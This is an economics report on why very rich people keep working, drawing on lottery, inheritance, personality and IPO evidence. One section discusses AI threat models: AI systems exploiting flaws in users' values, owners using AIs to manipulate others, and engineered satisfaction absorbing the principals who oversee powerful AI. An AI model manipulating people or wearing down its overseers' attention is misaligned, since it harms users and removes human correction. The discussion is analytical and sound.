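# Why founders, politicians and the very rich often keep working despite unlimited comfort

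## Why having enough money does not settle whether someone works

Most people work at least partly because they need the pay. Some people work even though they don't need it, such as founders who stay at the companies that made them billionaires, politicians who run for another term when they could live well on what they own, and investors in their nineties who still go to the office. Some explanations concern motives. Work may bring status, power or enjoyment, and people may lose more by leaving than outsiders suppose. Other explanations concern how people get into such positions, and which of them the public notices. The question has also come up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because a few people may come to control very powerful AI systems, and much would then depend on whether they stayed focused on the work.

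Some billionaires keep working long after they have enough money. George Joseph, who founded the insurance company Mercury General, still went to work at 103 with a net worth of $2.3 billion, according to Fortune's *America's billionaires are older than ever* (2025). The investor Warren Buffett announced at 94 that he would stop running Berkshire Hathaway, but insisted that he was not going to sit down and "watch soap operas". He gave up the chairmanship only at 96, after 56 years in it (Puri, 2026, *Warren Buffett Steps Down at 96 as Son Howard Takes Over Berkshire*). In November 2026, Jensen Huang returned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia 11 days after resigning. *Are tech founders and CEOs 'too big to fail?'* (Revell, 2026) links his return to the company's dependence on one man and its lack of succession planning, so Nvidia's need for him may explain his return as much as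 any desire to work.

Wanting to work despite having enough money isn't peculiar to the rich, at least if people can predict their own behaviour. Since the 1970s, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked American adults with jobs whether they would go on working if they got "enough money to live as comfortably as you would like". In 2024, 872 said they would continue and 461 said they would stop, so 65% expected to continue. In the raw counts from the survey's *richwork* table, the share was 69% in 1973 and has since ranged from 62% (2021) to 77% (1980).

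The answers are hypothetical, and "continue to work" could mean anything from two days a week in a bookshop to sixty hours a week in a boardroom. Lottery wins and inheritances are a better test because people actually receive the money. Still, if even half of those who say they would continue are right about themselves, the puzzle comes partly from the weak assumption that people work only for pay.

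### Four terms

Economists distinguish two ways that money affects how much people work. Under the **income effect**, people work less when they have more money because they need their earnings less. For example, a nurse who inherits and sells a house might go down to three days a week. Under the **substitution effect**, people work more when their hourly pay rises because each hour of leisure then means giving up more income. A plumber who finds she can charge double might start taking Saturday jobs.

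An inheritance has only an income effect, because it doesn't change the wage. A pay rise has both an income effect and a substitution effect, which influence hours worked in opposite directions. Success in business also has both effects, which is one reason a founder's behaviour is hard to interpret. The fortune makes further earnings unnecessary, but each hour of the founder's work is now worth far more.

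The substitution effect shows up in experiments. In *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-work Time*, Mas and Pallais (2019) offered job applicants randomised combinations of wages and hours, and used their choices to estimate how much they valued an hour away from work. Higher pay led people to choose more hours, but the effect was strong among those working few hours and much weaker among those already working many.

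The other two terms describe mistakes an observer can make. A **selection effect** is a pattern in a group that comes from who gets into it, not from what being in it does to people. Professional basketball players, for example, are tall because teams choose tall people, not because playing makes them grow. **Survivorship bias** is the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible, as when an investor compares the funds now on sale and misses the ones that closed. Both could apply here. Someone who would happily stop at $5 million seldom gets to $5 billion, and articles about billionaires who can't stop leave out the founder who sold the company and retired.

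### What is left when the money term vanishes

A small model helps to keep the motives apart. Suppose a person has an unearned income W, meaning rent, dividends and anything else that arrives without work, and can earn a wage w for each hour. They choose their hours of work, h, to make this sum as large as possible:

u(W + wh) + s(h) + p(h) + a(h) − d(h)

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption. The next three terms are what work itself brings. The first, s, is status, which corresponds to the status motive, the desire to be respected and ranked highly by others. The second, p, is power, which corresponds to the power motive, the desire to affect or control what other people do. The third, a, is enjoyment of the work. The last term, d, is the value of the leisure given up, which is substantial. For unemployed applicants, Mas and Pallais valued the leisure and household production lost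 to a full-time job at about 60% of what the work was worth after tax.

Write a prime for what one more hour adds, so that s′(0) is the status that comes with the first hour. Assume too that each further hour brings less than the one before. Then a person works at all only if the first hour is worth having:

w·u′(W) + s′(0) + p′(0) + a′(0) > d′(0)

The first term is the money. An extra dollar adds less satisfaction the more dollars a person already has, so u′(W) shrinks towards zero as W grows. For someone with a huge unearned income it drops out, and this remains:

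s′(0) + p′(0) + a′(0) > d′(0)

Having enough money removes the financial reason to work, but status, power and enjoyment remain as reasons. A very rich person will still work if these together make the first hour of work worth more to them than an hour of leisure.

Extra pay gives the very rich almost no financial reason to work. Suppose utility, u, is the natural logarithm of consumption, a common choice that makes every doubling of consumption worth the same. For someone living on $100,000 a year, an extra $100,000 adds ln(200,000/100,000), or 0.69. For someone living on $100 million a year, the same $100,000 adds ln(100.1/100), or 0.001. That is about 700 times less, so even a slight dislike of working would outweigh it.

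But the money term is negligible only if pay is small relative to the fortune. A founder who owns a third of a large company can gain far more than $100,000 from another year of work. If another year running the company lets them consume $110 million instead of $100 million, the gain is ln(1.1), or about 0.095. That is nearly a hundred times the 0.001 gained from an extra $100,000, and it might well matter. The logarithm may not hold at this level of consumption, since it is hard to see what another $10 million would add.

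Jobs also require a minimum amount of work. Nobody can run Nvidia for an hour a week, and the first hour of a chief executive's week may bring no status at all. The choice is therefore whether the status, power and enjoyment of the whole job outweigh all the leisure it takes up. As these motives weaken, a person in that position keeps working sixty hours a week rather than gradually cutting back, and leaves once the leisure is worth more to them than the job.

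*Non-pecuniary Work Incentive and Labor Supply* (Farzin and Akao, 2006) presents a fuller model of the same kind, in which work brings self-esteem, reputation and belonging as well as pay. When the wage is zero, a person works until the non-money benefit of another hour equals the value of the leisure given up for it, which is the condition above in another form. Unlike the simple model, this one also assumes that as people grow richer, the value of leisure rises faster than the value of work's non-money benefits. Above a certain income, therefore, richer people do less unpaid work.

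This assumption seems reasonable, since money can make time off more enjoyable. But it also makes it harder to explain why billionaires keep working, because their d′ should be unusually high. Farzin and Akao support the prediction only with casual observation. They also allow for people whose hours rise again at very high wages, and quote the economist James Morgan, who wrote in 1968 that the highest earners are "so driven to work, but by forces other than the monetary rewards", that taxes hardly deter them.

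There is some evidence that ordinary workers value work for much more than the money. Farzin and Akao cite a study by Winkelmann and Winkelmann, which used German survey data from 1984 to 1989 and estimated that income would have to rise sevenfold to make up for the satisfaction lost through unemployment. Losing a job involuntarily is very different from retiring on a fortune, so we can't assume the figure applies to the rich.

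### Two ways an engineered experience could end work

Engineered satisfaction is an experience or feedback designed to satisfy a drive without the achievement, rank or control it normally requires. Since money no longer affects whether a rich person works, such an experience could lead them to stop, either by reducing what they gain from working or by making not working more appealing.

Unlimited comfort could lead someone to stop working in two ways. It could supply status, power or enjoyment directly, so that work adds less. For example, if the appetite for admiration has some limit, a person who already feels admired without working gains less from the admiration that a first hour of work would bring (s′(0) falls). Comfort could also make time away from work better, so that giving up the first hour of leisure is a greater loss (d′(0) rises). Suppose the first hour of work brings 4 units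 of status, 3 of power and 3 of enjoyment, while an hour of leisure is worth 7. The person works, because 10 is more than 7. If the status is halved, the total falls to 8 and they still work. If power also falls by 2, the total is 6 and they stop. They would also stop if work still brought 10 units but an hour of leisure came to be worth 11.

A modest real example of the second route comes from Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), who asked in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* whether better video games had drawn young American men away from work. Between 2004–7 and 2014–17, men aged 21 to 30 increased their recreational computer time by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. Some of that increase would have happened anyway because they had more free time. The economists estimated how people divide extra free time among activities, and found that the added leisure accounted for a rise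 of only 22%. They attributed the remaining 38 percentage points to better technology.

"Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" estimates that a decade of improvement in video games raised the value of young men's time by 2.5% and cut their working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the fall in their hours over the period. It found no such reduction for older men. Better leisure can therefore reduce work, but the effect was small even in the group most drawn to games, and most of these men did not run large organizations.

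In the theory of Aguiar and colleagues, making an activity more enjoyable doesn't always lead people to spend more time on it. If people tire of it quickly, an improvement lets them get their fill sooner and leaves more time for other things. They spend more time on an improved activity only when the next hour of it stays nearly as good as the last, as it does with games for young men. An engineered pleasure that was overwhelming for twenty minutes might therefore reduce working hours less than a milder one that people never tired of. Aguiar and colleagues had no data on whether activities form habits and set that question aside, though for engineered satisfaction it may matter more than how quickly people tire.

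### Why the question arises for AI

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the AI safety writer Wei Dai argued that an AI could damage its users' values while trying to help them. He started from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on unfamiliar ones, and people can construct inputs, called adversarial examples, that make it fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust, since they also formed under a limited range of conditions and may lead people to bad judgments outside it.

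An AI that tries to find out what its user likes most searches for the experiences that get the strongest response. Some of those may get it by exploiting a flaw in the user, even if nobody intends harm. Dai worried that such systems could offer options "irresistible to some parts of our motivational systems", and gave stronger versions of video game and social media addiction as examples.

Dai's second problem involves ill will, because when several AIs serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use an AI to manipulate other people's values. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence, since an attacker can check whether the target has been persuaded, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* later took up the milder part of this worry, with the criticism that people fear "subversion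 rather than seduction". It reports that sexual role-playing was the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT conversation logs.

People can resist temptation by noticing its influence and reasoning their way out, and they often do. But they can also use reasoning to justify giving in, as when they find an excuse to watch one more episode of a show.

The stakes of absorption are highest for the people in charge. Absorption means giving so much time and attention to an experience that one stops exercising the control one holds. A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts and who is supposed to direct and oversee it. Oversight is informed checking of what the system does, with the ability and the will to correct it. An absorbed teenager loses some sleep and perhaps a job, but an absorbed principal leaves a powerful system with no one to correct it. For a principal,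 h in the model stands for hours of oversight.

The people likely to end up in control of superintelligent AI have arguably already turned comfort down, since they could have retired decades ago and kept working. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), an essay on superintelligent AI under the control of one or a few people, makes the related claim that the sort of person who would seize control is unlikely to deliberately blind themselves.

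In terms of the model, the reply is that for these people s′ + p′ + a′ exceeds d′ by enough to withstand whatever AI can do to either side. Their decision to keep working is evidence that the sum is larger than d′, given the leisure that money can buy today, but it doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't show what they would do if they could have the status and power without the work. A man who passes up the beach because he wants to win isn't much tempted by beaches, but he may be more susceptible than most people to a convincing experience of winning.

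## What lottery wins, inheritances and share windfalls do to work

People who keep working after making a fortune usually made it by working hard, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour how the money itself affects work. A better test would be to give people money regardless of how driven they are and see how their working hours change. Lotteries come close to this, because a prize makes winners richer without changing what they earn per hour.

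### Lottery winners in the United States

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) links the winnings that American lotteries report to the tax authorities with the winners' tax records. The 2023 working paper version covers 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. Two years before winning, they earned $34,541 on average, close to the $33,005 average for all working-age taxpayers, though more of them were single and male.

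Lottery players may still differ from other people in ways that tax records don't capture. The economists therefore compared people who had just won with people who would win in a later year. Both groups play the lottery and eventually win, so they differ mainly in when they win. The two groups' earnings moved together before the first group won. In the first year after the win, the winners' wages fell about 10% below those of the people who hadn't yet won, and they stayed down. A comparison with people who didn't win at all in the period gave almost the same result.

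Golosov and colleagues found that American lottery winners earned about $2.30 less in each of the five years after winning for every extra $100 of wealth. They also spread each prize over the rest of the winner's life to calculate the extra unearned income it provided per year. For each extra dollar of that income, households earned about 52 cents less and spent about 58 cents more. The two add up to more than a dollar because people who earn less also pay less tax.

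Households in the top quarter of the income distribution gave up 67 cents of earnings per extra dollar, compared with 31 cents in the bottom quarter. This could still fit the view that successful people care less about leisure, because an hour off costs a well-paid person more. Someone on $60 an hour loses $600 by taking ten hours off, while someone on $15 an hour has to take forty hours off to lose as much. The top quarter's cut was 2.2 times the bottom quarter's, so they gave up fewer hours if their hourly pay was more than 2.2 times as high.

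Better-paid winners were also less likely to quit. Each $100,000 of wealth lowered the chance that a winner had a job by 5.2 percentage points in the bottom quarter of earners and by 2.3 points in the top quarter. The better-paid winners mostly stayed in work and earned less, perhaps by dropping overtime or going part-time. A chief executive can't easily do that, so the way an accountant cuts back may be a poor guide to what a founder would do.

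Age also matters, because a moderate sum is sometimes enough to make people close to retirement stop work earlier. Among winners aged 62 to 64, about 43% would have been out of work for at least a year anyway, and an extra $100,000 raised that share by about 5 percentage points.

Among people who won between $30,000 and $300,000, earnings fell by more than $5.50 a year per $100 won. Among those who won over $1 million, they fell by less than $1 per $100. Golosov and colleagues point out that earnings can't go below zero. Someone who earns $35,000 a year and quits after winning $5 million gives up only 70 cents of annual earnings per $100 won. The smaller drop among the biggest winners is therefore consistent with most of them quitting or with many of them continuing to work, so it doesn't show that large fortunes discourage work less than small ones do.

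### Lottery winners in Sweden

Swedish winners cut back much less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied three Swedish lotteries in which they could identify exactly what was left to chance. In one, a scratch-card game called Triss, certain winners go on a morning television show and draw another ticket from a stack with a known mix of prizes, worth from 50,000 to 5 million kronor. When two people draw from the same kind of stack in the same year, only luck makes their prizes differ. Another lottery was a type of savings account that paid prizes instead of interest. Roughly half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s, so its winners are unlikely to be an unusual group of gamblers.

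According to a 2015 working paper by Cesarini and colleagues, a prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) reduced the winner's earnings by roughly 80,000 kronor in total over the next ten years, or about half of one year's average income. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than a decade. Most of the drop came from shorter hours, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

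In Sweden, winning the lottery reduced the winner's earnings more than their spouse's. Including the spouse's response raised the total fall in earnings by only 24%. If couples simply pooled their wealth and used it to work less, it shouldn't matter which of them won.

### Why the two estimates differ

The American and Swedish figures differ partly because they measure different things. The American figure of 52 cents is the cut in yearly pre-tax earnings for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income, over the first five years after the win. The Swedish figures in the published paper come from a lifetime model that the economists fitted to after-tax earnings. They fall from 17 cents per dollar for a winner aged 20 to 4 cents for one aged 60. A 60-year-old will spend much of the prize in retirement, when there are no earnings left to cut, so the lifetime figure at that age is bound to be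 small.

But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the European responses were still noticeably smaller when Golosov and colleagues put the studies on a comparable footing. They warn against using one country's estimate for another. Prize size is an unlikely explanation. Swedish prizes were smaller on average, and in the American data smaller prizes went with larger cuts per dollar, so the Swedish response should have been bigger. Perhaps Swedes already had more of the leisure they wanted, through long holidays and generous leave, but that is a guess.

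For example, a single person might earn $60,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $30 an hour, and then win $100,000 after tax. If the hourly wage stays the same, any fall in earnings comes from working fewer hours.

| Estimate used | Fall in yearly earnings | Hours given up per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues, average over ten years | $800 | 27 |
| Golosov and colleagues, all prizes | $2,300 | 77 |
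| Golosov and colleagues, prizes of $30,000 to $300,000 | more than $5,500 | more than 183 |

Someone who wins $100,000 takes about three and a half extra days off a year by the Swedish estimate, and between two weeks and about a month by the American ones. In every case the winner still works at least nine-tenths of their old hours, which isn't surprising, since nobody can live on that much for long.

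Winners also didn't use the money to go into business. Income from self-employment fell among the Americans, and Swedish winners became less likely to be self-employed. Cesarini and colleagues note that this conflicts with several earlier studies, in which people who came into money were more likely to start working for themselves. If the lottery results are right, giving ordinary people some financial security doesn't turn them into founders. This is some evidence that founders were unusual before they were rich, although $140,000 may be too little to free anyone to build a company.

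### Heirs

Inheritances can be much larger than typical lottery prizes, but their effect on work is harder to isolate. Heirs often know for years that the money is coming and may already have chosen an easier career because of it. Golosov and colleagues observe that this kind of research tends to understate the effect of expected money when it treats that money as a surprise. Heirs also differ from other people in upbringing, schooling and connections.

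The industrialist Andrew Carnegie thought that leaving a son a great fortune would usually deaden his talents and energy. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993) tested the idea in *The Carnegie Conjecture*, using American tax data on people before and after they inherited. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. The researchers also found weaker evidence that heirs who stayed in the labour force worked less.

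This supports Carnegie up to a point. In the early 1980s, $150,000 was worth about half a million of today's dollars. That is enough to retire a few years early or take a long break, but it isn't the sort of fortune Carnegie had in mind. The study is better evidence that moderate wealth lets some people stop working than that great wealth ruins the children of the rich.

Heirs who run the family company are closer to the people this report is about. They hold demanding jobs with status and power, and many of them have those jobs because of who their parents were. In *Managing the Family Firm*, Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues (2018) recorded the working diaries of 1,114 chief executives in six countries and compared members of the owning family with professionals hired from outside. The family chief executives worked 9% fewer hours, which would be about four and a half hours less than a professional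 who works 50 hours a week.

Bandiera and colleagues found that longer hours went with better company performance, and that the difference in hours could account for about 18% of the performance gap between the two kinds of firm. This counts against the idea that the family members worked less because they were more efficient or had more capable deputies, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that their shorter hours hurt performance.

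To find out why the hours differed, they looked at days when working became less attractive. Heavy monsoon rain in India makes getting to the office harder, and a big sports event makes staying home more appealing. On such days the gap widened because the family chief executives cut their hours more than the professionals did. Both events raise d′ in the work model, as better video games did for young men.

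Family members may work less than the professionals because they like leisure more, since nobody chose them for their appetite for work. Or they may like leisure just as much and be freer to take it, since a hired manager who skips work for the cricket risks being fired. Bandiera and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Either way, a powerful job doesn't by itself make its holder indifferent to entertainment, and having no boss makes it easier to give in. Still, these people worked more than nine-tenths of a professional's hours, so it would be an exaggeration to call them absorbed in leisure.

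### An unfinished test at Anthropic

Several thousand people became rich at about the same time in November 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market and sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees then held an estimated $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). The median American lottery winner in the study by Golosov and colleagues gained about $44,000, a thousandth of that average.

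The average is misleading because people who joined early hold far more. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes a breakdown by Andrew Benson that assumes the company is worth $2 trillion, somewhat more than its actual value. On that assumption, people hired in 2024 hold $200 million to $300 million each, and the roughly 3,000 hired in 2026 hold $10 million to $20 million each. Other estimates are lower. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports one in which up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. These figures all come from models because the company hasn't published what each person owns.

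Nobody can spend most of this wealth yet. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, adds that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first day's allowance at 315 million shares, for current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers who aren't founders. At $83 a share, that is about $26 billion.

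Even a tenth of $44 million is $4.4 million, more than about 99% of the American lottery winners received. An employee who has been there for several years may already have enough to stop working, but most of the staff are newer than that. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of them joined within roughly the last nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

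Short tenure matters because of vesting, the process by which employees earn their shares by staying. Technology companies commonly vest a grant over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. If Anthropic's grants work like this, someone hired nine months ago with a $12 million grant would get none of it if they left now, and would earn $3 million for each year they stayed. Unlike a lottery prize, the grant has a very strong substitution effect, because it pays them so much to keep working. An employee in that position who keeps working hasn't shown that they would work without the money.

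The share price has also fluctuated. It opened at $111.50, fell to $73.85 within a week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At those prices, a holding worth $44 million at the offer price would have been worth between $39 million and $59 million. People may well wait until they have the cash before deciding what to do with the rest of their lives.

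Reports describe AI employees as cautious spenders. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which wealth managers say clients are asking about houses, furniture and help for relatives. Groups of AI employees who book the private wine room at one San Francisco restaurant often drink water and fail to reach the minimum bill. Huxiu quotes the founder of a private jet company, who says he has met almost no Anthropic employees interested in flying with him, though many wanted his other product, a fund that lets them swap their shares for a more diversified portfolio.

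A taste for modest living doesn't show that these people care about the work more than about comfort. Someone who doesn't want a jet needs less money to retire, so frugal employees could find it easier to leave than extravagant ones. The stories also come from people who sell luxuries or manage wealth, and they describe the customers who happened to turn up and don't record the hours anyone worked.

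On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question of departures. Reports from the first two weeks cover houses, taxes and selling plans rather than resignations, but few resignations would mean little while so much stock is still locked up. The founders' choices are also hard to interpret. By Huxiu's account, they sold about $280 million of shares each, but they keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

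Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017), in *Going Entrepreneurial?*, used American census records that match workers to employers, and found that going public leads more employees to leave. The extra departures were to start-ups, while the rate of departures to established firms didn't change. They suggest that employees with stock now had enough money to risk joining or founding a young company. So a wave of resignations at Anthropic alone wouldn't mean that wealth had ended anyone's ambition, since people might have swapped one demanding job for another.

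Lottery winners did the opposite and became less likely to work for themselves. Both findings make sense if money lets people do more of what they already wanted. People who join a young technology company have often thought about starting one, while the typical lottery winner, earning $34,541, wants some time off. The size of the windfall could also explain part of the difference.

Anthropic also chose its staff partly for their motives. The company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. An ambitious applicant can guess the right answer, so the question probably filters candidates less well than intended. But if it works at all, Anthropic's employees are a poor guide to how people in general respond to wealth.

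All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and Huxiu reports that about half of the employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. The money term in the work model vanishes only for what people spend on themselves. An extra dollar given to someone poor may be worth as much after the donor's first $10 million as before. A committed donor therefore still has a financial reason to work, however comfortable they are.

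This may still provide a good test. Benson's figures are $70 million to $95 million for each employee hired in 2025, around five times as much as for those hired in 2026. Two engineers with similar skills and motives who joined a few months apart could therefore end up with very different fortunes, for reasons that have little to do with how driven they are. If the richer one is more likely to retire once both have vested and can sell, that would be evidence that money on this scale leads even people chosen for their commitment to stop working. Nobody can make that comparison properly until the 2026 hires have vested, which on a four-year schedule means about 2030.

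### Few of these fortunes could buy any comfort

The best evidence concerns sums far too small to show how people behave when money is effectively unlimited. Only about 1% of the winners studied by Golosov and colleagues got more than $2.8 million before tax. A 44-year-old who spread that sum to the age of 80 at 2.5% interest would get about $114,000 a year, and tax would take a good part of it. That is a comfortable income, but people living on it still have to choose what they can afford. The Swedish estimate is for a prize of $140,000, and the inheritances that quadrupled the rate of leaving work had about the same nominal value.

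The results also can't be scaled up to very large fortunes. If each $100 of wealth always reduced yearly earnings by $2.30, someone earning $60,000 a year would stop working entirely at about $2.6 million, and the formula would predict the same earnings, zero, with $3 million as with $3 billion. At that level, whether people work depends on the other motives, which tax records don't measure.

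## How selection and survivorship shape the picture of the hard-working rich

Lottery studies cover all winners, including those nobody has heard of, whereas beliefs about the very rich come mostly from a few dozen famous people. Those examples are skewed by a selection effect in who gets rich or powerful and by survivorship bias in who stays in the news.

The filters lead to different mistakes. If hard workers are more likely to get rich, then the rich really do work hard, but their hard work doesn't show that money has no effect on them. If the press loses interest in people who retire, the rich may not work as hard as they seem to.

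### Who gets rich

As an invented example, suppose 10% of people are highly driven, and 1% of them get rich, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. In a population of 100,000, 100 of the 10,000 driven people would get rich, as would 90 of the other 90,000. Driven people would make up 53% of the rich despite being only 10% of the population, even though getting rich changed nobody's character. And 99% of driven people would never get rich.

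More generally, if a share p of people are driven, and they are r times as likely to get rich as everyone else, their share of the rich is:

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 10% of people are driven (p = 0.1) and they are ten times as likely as others to reach the top (r = 10), they make up 1/1.9, or 53%, of those at the top. Great success usually takes several steps, and the advantages multiply, so selection can be strict overall even when plenty of ordinary people get through each step. If driven people are ten times as likely to start a company, and driven founders are ten times as likely as other founders to make it enormous, then r is 100 and driven people make up 92% of those at the top.

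Such a filter can hide the income effect. A founder might work 70 hours a week before getting rich and 55 afterward, while an employee works 40. The fortune has cut the founder's hours by about a fifth, but anyone who compares the two today will see the founder working 15 hours more than the employee, and may conclude that money doesn't make people work less.

Some evidence suggests that people who start businesses care about more than money even before they have much of it. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most entrepreneurs start out earning less than they could as employees, and that their earnings grow more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35%, so someone who could have earned $100,000 in a job would make roughly $65,000. The gap could not be explained by weaker employees going into business for themselves. Hamilton concluded that self-employment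 has substantial benefits besides money.

Dillon and Stanton offer a more financial explanation. People who try self-employment can carry on if they do well and go back to a job if they don't, so a typical year's earnings understate the value of trying. In their model, once this option is counted, the median man should not expect to lose money by trying.

The option better explains why people try running a business than why they would stay for ten years on two-thirds of the pay. Some who stay may be too optimistic or have lost touch with the kind of job they used to do. The self-employed also include many plumbers and shopkeepers who will never be rich. But if founders tend to be people who would accept lower pay to run their own business, many of those who later make a fortune already had a reason to work that the money doesn't remove.

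### What German millionaires are like

The best data on rich people's personalities come from Germany. *The personality traits of self-made and inherited millionaires* (Leckelt, König and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,125 people who had at least €1 million with 23,721 people who had less than €800,000. Both groups filled in the same short questionnaire on five broad traits and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

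Millionaires differed most in their willingness to take risks, which was higher by 0.63 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary. They were also less neurotic, meaning less inclined to worry, by 0.50, more open to new experiences by 0.33, and more extraverted by 0.22. The gap was only 0.18 for conscientiousness, the trait closest to hard work, which is measured partly by whether people say they are thorough workers.

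If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen millionaire will be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen non-millionaire about 67% of the time, and more conscientious about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

Wealth could shape personality as well as result from it. To separate the two, Leckelt and colleagues compared 517 millionaires who credited their wealth mainly to running a business with 136 who credited it to gifts, inheritance or marriage. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the self-made averaged 6.8 on the risk scale and the inheritors 5.8, while most people without a fortune averaged 5.1. If money made people bold, the inheritors should be as bold as the self-made. Leckelt and colleagues take the gap as a sign that personality helped produce the wealth, but they call the evidence only suggestive because they surveyed people at a single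 time. Building a successful company might well make someone bolder than inheriting one does.

The survey also included 626 people who weren't rich but credited their own business for what they had. They were almost exactly as conscientious as the self-made millionaires, scoring 6.04 against 6.05 on a seven-point scale, but the millionaires took more risks and worried less. This fits the idea that hard work is common among people who run businesses, and that a few of them become rich because their risks pay off. Others took risks just as boldly and lost. Because they aren't among the millionaires, some of what looks like a winning personality may be luck.

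An earlier German study, *The rich are different* (Leckelt, Richter and colleagues, 2019), found a similar profile in a sample of only 130 wealthy people, who were also more narcissistic than the general population.

These differences are much smaller than the one in the invented example. If "highly driven" means scoring as high on some trait as the top tenth of people who aren't rich, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations would mean that about 14% of millionaires qualify. A gap of 0.63 would mean that about 26% do. Reaching 53% would take a gap of about 1.35, more than twice the largest one that Leckelt and colleagues found.

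So these traits seem to have a fairly weak effect on who becomes a millionaire. The effect of drive itself could be stronger, since the questionnaire didn't cover how badly people wanted to win or whether they could imagine stopping, and three questions per trait give only a rough measurement. The effect could also be stronger among billionaires. Only 61 respondents had €10 million or more, and the richest had €131 million. Among the self-made, richer respondents fitted the profile more closely, mostly because they were more willing to take risks.

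### Who gets noticed

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 founders who got rich 20 years ago still work, and that the press covers half of those 700 but only one in fifty of the 300 who stopped. These numbers are also invented. Readers would come across 350 founders who work and 6 who don't, so 98% of the founders they read about would be working, compared with 70% of the whole group.

With the same press habits, the picture changes surprisingly little if far fewer founders work:

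| Founders still working, out of 1,000 | Working founders in the news | Departed founders in the news | Share of founders in the news who work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 350 | 6 | 98% |
| 500 | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| 300 | 150 | 14 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 74% |

News coverage likely favors founders who still work, because they launch products and give interviews. The size of this bias is a guess, but if working founders were 27 times as likely to appear in the news as retired ones, they would make up three-quarters of the founders in the news even if nine in ten founders had quit. Someone who has read about a hundred tireless founders therefore knows very little about how many founders are tireless.

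The best known of Nvidia's three founders is Jensen Huang, its chief executive. Far fewer people know of Curtis Priem, who was its chief technical officer for a decade and retired in 2003 (Fortune, 2024). He sold most of his shares after the company went public in 1999 and had an estimated $30 million in late 2023, when the shares he once held would have been worth $70 billion. The third founder, Chris Malachowsky, is a billionaire and still works there as a senior vice president (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three kept working, but anyone who judged by Huang alone would think all three did.

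Priem seems to have swapped one kind of project for another rather than simply choosing comfort, though he does own a private jet. He left Nvidia partly because of a stormy marriage that ended in divorce, according to TechSpot's *This Nvidia co-founder lives a philanthropic, manifesto-writing, "off the grid" life*. He gave most of his fortune to his old university, including $40 million for a concert hall, EMPAC, according to *This Nvidia Cofounder Could Have Been Worth $70 Billion* on the hall's own website. He has said that philanthropy gives him "purpose and sanity", and he also writes unpublished manifestos about how to repair the earth.

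Journalists did eventually write about Priem, because Nvidia became enormously valuable and readers enjoy stories about missed billions. They don't write such articles about founders who left companies that merely did well.

Articles about rich people who kept working are easier to find than articles about those who stopped. *He went from working in a factory to being rich enough* (Fore, 2026) profiles Bill Holland, a Canadian fund manager who could have retired at 32. At 67, he still takes public transport to his Toronto office five days a week. The article compares him with Warren Buffett and Elon Musk, though Holland attributes his success largely to luck. His dedication is real, but a man who made the same money and retired at 32 wouldn't have got a headline.

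Some people who sell their companies stay visible by taking another public job, so they look as if they never stopped working. Barbara Corcoran sold her New York property business for $66 million in 2001, and most people now know her from the TV show *Shark Tank*. In *Shark Tank's Barbara Corcoran* (Pringle, 2023), she rejects the idea that wealth takes punishing hours.

Research on chief executives' habits can have the same problem. *The Work-Habit Premium* (Kendzia, Diaz de la Rosa and Dela Cruz, 2025) covers the daily routines of 22 chief executives of very large American companies, including Apple, Tesla and Walmart. They worked an average of 11.5 hours a day, ranging from 6.4 to 18, but these figures seem to be based on only ten of them. An executive who tells an interviewer about an 18-hour day may be unusual or exaggerating. A separate group of 89 chief executives from outside the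 S&P 500, an index of large American companies, worked over two hours less per day.

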